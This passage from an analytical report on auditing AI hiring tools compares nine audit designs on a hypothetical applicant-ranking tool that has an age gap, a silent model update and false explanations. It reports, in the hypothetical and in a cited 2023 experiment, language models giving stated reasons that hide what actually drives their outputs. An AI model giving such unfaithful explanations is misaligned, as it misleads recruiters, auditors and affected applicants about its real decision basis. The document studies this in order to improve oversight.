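These terms made it hard for pymetrics to hide a bad result, but the audit was narrow. The researchers did not test whether the games identified good employees or were fair to disabled people. A tool that selected people at random could also satisfy the four-fifths rule. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, so it was partly the company's own account of its audit. But anyone can read the paper and see these limits, so a journalist could easily challenge an exaggerated claim about the result.

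### Failures of auditing and failures of the law

Better auditors could have prevented only some of the problems in New York.

| Where the problem lay | Evidence | Could better auditors have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The law omits tools that employers don't weight most heavily, and bias by age or disability | No |
| Discretion | 23 of the 26 employers that replied said the law didn't apply to them | No |
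| Enforcement | The department found one problem where the Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones | No |
| Auditing | Random test scores, guessed demographics and employers' own staff acting as auditors | Mostly |

The evidence points mainly to the first three. The Center for Democracy & Technology also thinks the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. New York's experience is a poor test of Power's argument, because he worried about societies that audit too much and most employers in the city seem never to have had an audit.

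His argument fits the audits that took place better. An employer that posts an analysis of random numbers has produced the paperwork but learned nothing, which is pure decoupling. Stronger enforcement alone could lead to more audits like this, so the city would also need to check their quality.

In other cases, audits clearly changed behaviour. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution when a regulator with real powers received honest reports, and IBM and Microsoft improved their face analysis programs after the Gender Shades study named them. In both cases, a bad result hurt the company and was hard to hide. In New York, a bad result mainly hurts an employer that publishes it.

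The city could remove much of this advantage by collecting the audits itself. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. The city could also require employers that use a hiring tool but consider it outside the law to file a short statement of their reasons, including how much weight they give the tool's output. The agency could then check a random sample of the statements and require any employer that had filed neither an audit nor a statement to explain why.

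## Published audit designs compared on one case

An employer that wants an audit of its hiring tool can choose among many published designs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current efforts to assure AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Two honest auditors can therefore examine the same tool and report different things if they follow different designs.

### A hiring tool with three hidden faults

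Suppose a retail chain uses a vendor's tool to rank job applicants. The vendor built the tool on a language model rented from a frontier developer, and the retailer approved the tool in March after a demonstration. It has three faults that nobody has noticed.

In its first year, the tool shortlisted 1,800 of the 6,000 applicants under 50 (30 per cent) and 440 of the 2,000 aged 50 or over (22 per cent). The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's is 0.73, and with this many applicants the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

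*The false explanations.* The tool gives recruiters a reason for each low ranking, most often that the applicant lacks supervisory experience. Adding that experience to 200 of these CVs moves only 24 of them up, whereas deleting the graduation year instead moves 130 up. The explanations therefore hide the probable cause of the age gap.

In May the developer replaced the model with a new version under the same name without telling the vendor. The age gap stayed about the same, but one in six people the tool would have shortlisted in March no longer made the list.

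Real models can give false explanations of this kind. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models tended to choose (A) for new questions too, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

Three companies hold the evidence. The retailer has the shortlists and the applicants' ages, the vendor has the tool's code and the instructions it gives the model, and only the developer knows when the model changed.

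### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI. The company must adopt a policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and managing suppliers. The company decides which ones it needs and justifies its choices in a "statement of applicability".

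A certification body reads the documents first and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. Certifiers of all kinds of management systems follow an older standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from certifying a system they recently helped design. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for those that certify AI management. The IEC (2025), one of the two bodies behind the standard, says these requirements help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff.

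The standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes a mandatory annex on audit time. Rules on audit time could stop certifiers from competing to do the quickest audit, which was a problem in Gujarat, where many plants paid less than a proper audit cost. But ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for the standard, so a rejected applicant would have to buy it to learn what the certifier was supposed to do.

If the vendor applied for this certificate, the auditor should ask how the vendor learns that a supplier has changed a model. The vendor has no way of knowing, and the auditor should record that as a failure to manage suppliers. The audit could therefore expose this weakness even before the silent update happened. It would be much less likely to detect the update itself, because the auditor doesn't compare the model's behaviour in March and May.

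The certifier would probably miss the age gap, because the standard sets no minimum ratio and the retailer holds the shortlists. A careful auditor might notice that the vendor's impact assessment covered sex and race but not age, but that would show only that nobody had looked for an age gap. The certifier would probably miss the false explanations too, because the auditor checks that the vendor tests its systems but doesn't repeat the tests.

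### Certifying the tool

IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme of the engineering association IEEE, certifies a particular product or service. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor first considers how much harm the product could do, which determines which criteria apply. The applicant then supplies evidence for each one. An early certificate went to Vienna's municipal utility group for a program that sorts customers' emails.

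An assessor applying the bias criteria should ask which groups a hiring tool could disadvantage, and age is an obvious answer. The vendor would have to admit that it never tested for age, and might then ask the retailer for the data. The fault in the explanations is harder to find. They are clear and relevant to the job, so they would impress an assessor who only read a sample. An assessor would have to ask for evidence that the stated reasons affect the ranking. CertifAIEd would miss the silent update, because the vendor can't report a change it doesn't know about.

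ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes audit criteria with the help of more than 3,200 contributors. An auditor decides whether the company passes or fails each criterion, and someone who helped a company prepare may not audit it. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* applies similar ideas to companies that buy AI, like the retailer, and links to ForHumanity's certification schemes for them. ("AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.)

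The guidance defines "adverse impact" as a selection rate below a fairness threshold that an ethics committee sets, such as 70, 80 or 90 per cent. The retailer's ratio is 0.73, so the audit would flag the age gap at a threshold of 80 per cent but not at 70 per cent.

ForHumanity also expects a company to document a system's underlying logic and the relevance of the features it uses. For this tool, that documentation work should reveal the graduation year and cast doubt on the explanations. The guidance includes a confidential channel for people affected by a system to report harm, so a report from a 58-year-old who was repeatedly left off the shortlist could prompt an investigation. The guidance also covers monitoring after purchase and the terms of the contract. The retailer could use the contract to demand notice of every model update, but this would work only if the vendor had obtained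 the same promise from the developer.

### Two designs based on European rules

Luciano Floridi and colleagues published capAI in March 2022 to help companies check their own systems against the EU's AI Act, then a proposal. The company completes an internal review that follows the system from design to retirement. It also prepares a summary for the EU's public database of high-risk systems. It can add a scorecard for customers and the public that describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance.

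The vendor's own staff could test the explanations in an afternoon, since they have the tool and need nobody's permission. They could also catch the silent update if their monitoring included ranking the same CVs repeatedly. They would still need the retailer's shortlists to measure the age gap. But staff who found a fault would report it only to colleagues who want to sell the tool. The detailed review stays confidential, and a scorecard on purpose and values could look excellent even if the explanations were false.

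Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues developed, relies on a team of outsiders from different fields. The team first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees with the system's owner on what it may examine. It then works through realistic scenarios of people using the system and relates the problems it finds to the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Finally, it recommends ways to resolve the problems, including conflicts between two values.

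One team examined a program in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial, the program's alerts had not significantly improved dispatchers' ability to recognise cardiac arrest. The team considered whether dispatchers could trust an alert without an explanation, a question that accuracy testing does not cover.

A team like this would have a good chance of finding both the age gap and the false explanations. Its members would talk to recruiters and should think to ask about older applicants, and a computer scientist could alter CVs to see what changed the rankings. But no fixed list requires either step, so much depends on who joins the team. If the team finished in April, it would miss the silent update unless the retailer had agreed to optional follow-up work.

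### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Most tools for responsible AI come with no evidence that they work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cite a review in which about two thirds of such tools showed not even suggestive evidence. They set five requirements for a better process. It should:

1. cover both how people built a system and what resulted;
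2. cover every stage and everyone involved;
3. give clear instructions;
4. lead to concrete recommendations;
5. have evidence that it is usable and effective.

The prototype's designers call the process "assurance" and reserve "audit" for checks that look back at results and tend to be punitive. For accountants, however, an audit is itself a way of giving assurance. In practice, the prototype resembles several of the audits described earlier.

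The assessor begins by identifying the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. A chart shows how much responsibility each group has at each stage, from deciding whether to use AI to monitoring the finished system. The assessor interviews people from each group and collects data, code, models and documents. A grid called a maturity matrix then describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate rows for process and outcome.

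For example, one pair of rows concerns whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered how people do the job today is lagging on process. If the old way of working is better in every relevant respect, the system is lagging on outcome. The assessor finally gives the whole system one of four ratings:

1. inadequate access to evaluate it;
2. adequate access, but practice below the industry's baseline expectations;
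3. adequate access and baseline practice, but no evidence of best practice;
4. adequate access and best practice.

The lowest rating works like a financial auditor's disclaimer, because it reports that the assessor couldn't reach a conclusion.

The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 staff. They interviewed four employees about a private company's tool for tagging business documents. Managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, so they had pushed for the tool despite little evidence that it was feasible. The company hardly consulted the intended users and never deployed the tool. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The researchers also interviewed seven people about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. One user wanted to know how the model affected people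 seeking housing but had no way to find out.

These useful findings came from interviews alone. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance figures or documents in either trial, so they tested the process half of the prototype but not the outcome half. They also interviewed nobody in need of housing, and a user who works with such people doubted that they would understand the questions. The document tool had already been shut down, so the trial couldn't show whether an earlier assessment would have prevented the shutdown.

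Six practitioners, mostly from large financial and car companies, then gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. They generally found the prototype comprehensive and easy to learn, but one could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped fund the research.

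Auditing the hiring tool would test the prototype's weakest points. If the retailer supplied its shortlists, an assessor checking outcomes should find the age gap. Interviews with the vendor would reveal that nobody had tested whether the explanations were true, but finding out whether they were would take an experiment. The monitoring rows should show that the vendor does not know about updates, and a later visit might detect the change itself. Some of the practitioners thought the prototype needed changes, such as a separate role for "integrators", for companies that build on other companies' models, as this vendor does.

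The rating compares the system with the industry's baseline expectations, which worries me more than the use of a single rating. If most vendors ignore age, a tool that ignores it may still meet those expectations.

### Applying the designs described earlier

An ethics-based audit like AstraZeneca's would compare the retailer's conduct with its own principles, mainly through interviews and documents. If the auditor asked for evidence that the tool was fair, they would learn that the retailer had only watched a demonstration. That could lead the retailer to calculate the ratio and find the age gap. The auditor would probably miss the false explanations and the silent update, because neither appears in the retailer's documents. These limits don't apply to all ethics-based audits, since some do test systems.

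The three-layered approach, which links audits of the developer, the model and the application, could expose all three faults. The governance audit should check whether the developer tells customers about updates. The model audit could show that the model's stated reasons are unreliable, and the application audit would compare the shortlists by age and test the explanations in the tool itself. Completing all three audits would be difficult, though, because the three auditors may work at different times for different clients, and only selected applications are audited, so the retailer's tool might never be.

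An audit at AAL-2, the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, concentrates on the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor build a statistical signature of the audited model and compare it with the model in service, which is the most direct way to detect the silent update. Auditors at this level also look for behaviour that is hard to detect, so they might find that the model gives false reasons in general. They would miss the age gap, because the developer's records don't include the retailer's shortlists.

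The same researchers loosely estimate that such an audit might cost $1 million or more, which would be $125 or more for each of the retailer's 8,000 applicants. That cost makes sense for a developer whose model serves millions of people, but it would be far too much to spend on finding that one retailer's ratio is 0.73.

### The nine designs side by side

"Not specified" means that the design sets no general rule, even if an individual contract might.

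| Design | Criteria | Object | Access | Who may audit | Who pays | What is published | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The standard, with controls the company selects | The company's management of AI | Documents, records, staff | A certification body | The company | The certificate's status and scope, on request | Three years, with yearly checks |
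| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE's criteria on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | A product or service | Evidence the applicant supplies | Assessors IEEE has authorised | The applicant | The certification mark | Not specified in the criteria |
| ForHumanity | Pass-or-fail criteria, with some thresholds set by an ethics committee | Governance and one or more systems | Evidence for each criterion | Trained auditors who haven't advised the company | The company | The certificate, and the company's own report on its data | Normally a year |
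| capAI | The proposed EU AI Act and the company's values | One system, from design to retirement | Whatever the company's staff can see | The company itself | The company | A database entry for high-risk systems, and an optional scorecard | Not specified, but monitoring continues |
| Z-Inspection | The EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI | One system in its setting | Agreed at the start | A mixed team without conflicts of interest | Not specified | Agreed at the start | Not specified, with optional follow-up |
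| Carnegie Mellon prototype | A matrix of good practice | One system's process and outcomes | Interviews, data, code, models, documents | Mainly outside specialists, but qualified insiders can use it too | Not specified | Not specified | Until the next assessment, ideally after each stage |
| Ethics-based auditing | Moral principles or norms, often the company's own | A process, organisation or system | Not specified | Internal or outside auditors | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
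| Three-layered approach | Different for each layer | Developer, model and application | Agreed with each company | Outside auditors | Not specified | Selected evidence, with most governance reports private | Not specified, but the audits repeat |
| AAL-2 audit | The company's claims and policies, regulations, best practice | A frontier developer's systems and practices | Grey-box access, logs, documents, interviews | Accredited evaluators | Not specified, though AAL-3 rules out the auditee | A summary or redacted report | Until a key assumption fails |

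### Differences of purpose and of principle

Although the nine designs use different terms, they all expect someone to examine the people and procedures around a model as well as its replies, and they all depend on the company's cooperation. None sets its own minimum for the ratio between two groups, so the age gap counts as a failure only if a law, a contract or the company itself sets a threshold.

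Many of the differences between the designs come from their different purposes. A management certificate helps a buyer who has no shortlists to examine yet choose among vendors, whereas Z-Inspection helps people understand one system in depth. Partly for the same reason, the results stay valid for different lengths of time. A conclusion about how a company assigns responsibility can reasonably stand for three years, but one about the tool's rankings was out of date within two months. The designs conflict only if the vendor presents its management certificate as proof that the tool is fair.

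The choice between self-assessment and outside assessment also depends at first on the purpose of the audit. A vendor should check its own tool before launch, and capAI helps it do so. The choice becomes one of principle when the vendor asks the retailer to rely on the result. Kim and colleagues designed their prototype mainly for outsiders, whose independence makes a favourable result more believable, although they say qualified people inside a company can use it too. Under capAI, the company's own judgement is enough, as it is under the AI Act for most hiring tools.

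The designs also differ on who decides what counts as fair. ForHumanity lets a committee set the threshold, ethics-based auditing may let the company choose the whole principle, and the Carnegie Mellon matrix follows good industry practice. All three leave older applicants dependent on other people's standards. Z-Inspection comes closest to giving them a voice because it starts from the people a system affects, but it doesn't let them set the criteria.

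Publication is also a matter of principle, because a private report may serve the retailer but doesn't help applicants. The designs with the most detailed methods for finding faults mostly let the company keep the findings private, and several don't specify who pays the auditor.

### An outside check

The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in September 2026 that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than people. The hiring case shows how each of these failures could happen.

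A one-off assessment of the vendor's tool would miss later changes in its behaviour, which the developer can make without touching the vendor's code. An AAL-2 audit could accurately describe the developer's safety practices as good while 2,000 older applicants competed at a disadvantage. A certificate could protect the vendor more than the applicants if it reassured the retailer's lawyers but nobody had calculated the ratio.

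Earlier advice from the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) helps with the last two problems. It recommended matching an assessment's independence and specificity to its goals, and disclosing the methods, the assumptions and the version of the system examined. If the goal is fair treatment of applicants, someone independent of the vendor should examine the shortlists. Disclosing the version would normally reveal an update, but here the developer updated the tool without changing its name, so the report would need to include something a buyer could check later, such as how the tool ranked a fixed set of CVs.

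The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. That is true of many risks, but the faults in this tool are unusually easy to measure. An auditor working for the retailer could find all three as follows:

1. Compare the shortlisting rates of older and younger applicants.
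2. Change the part of a CV that an explanation blames, and see whether the ranking moves.
3. Rank the same 500 CVs every week, and investigate any shift larger than the tool's normal variation from one run to the next.

None of these tests requires access to the model's weights or the developer's internal records. An auditor could add them to any of the nine designs if the retailer shared its shortlists and the vendor allowed repeated testing. The retailer can get the vendor's permission in the contract before buying the tool, when the vendor has the most reason to agree.
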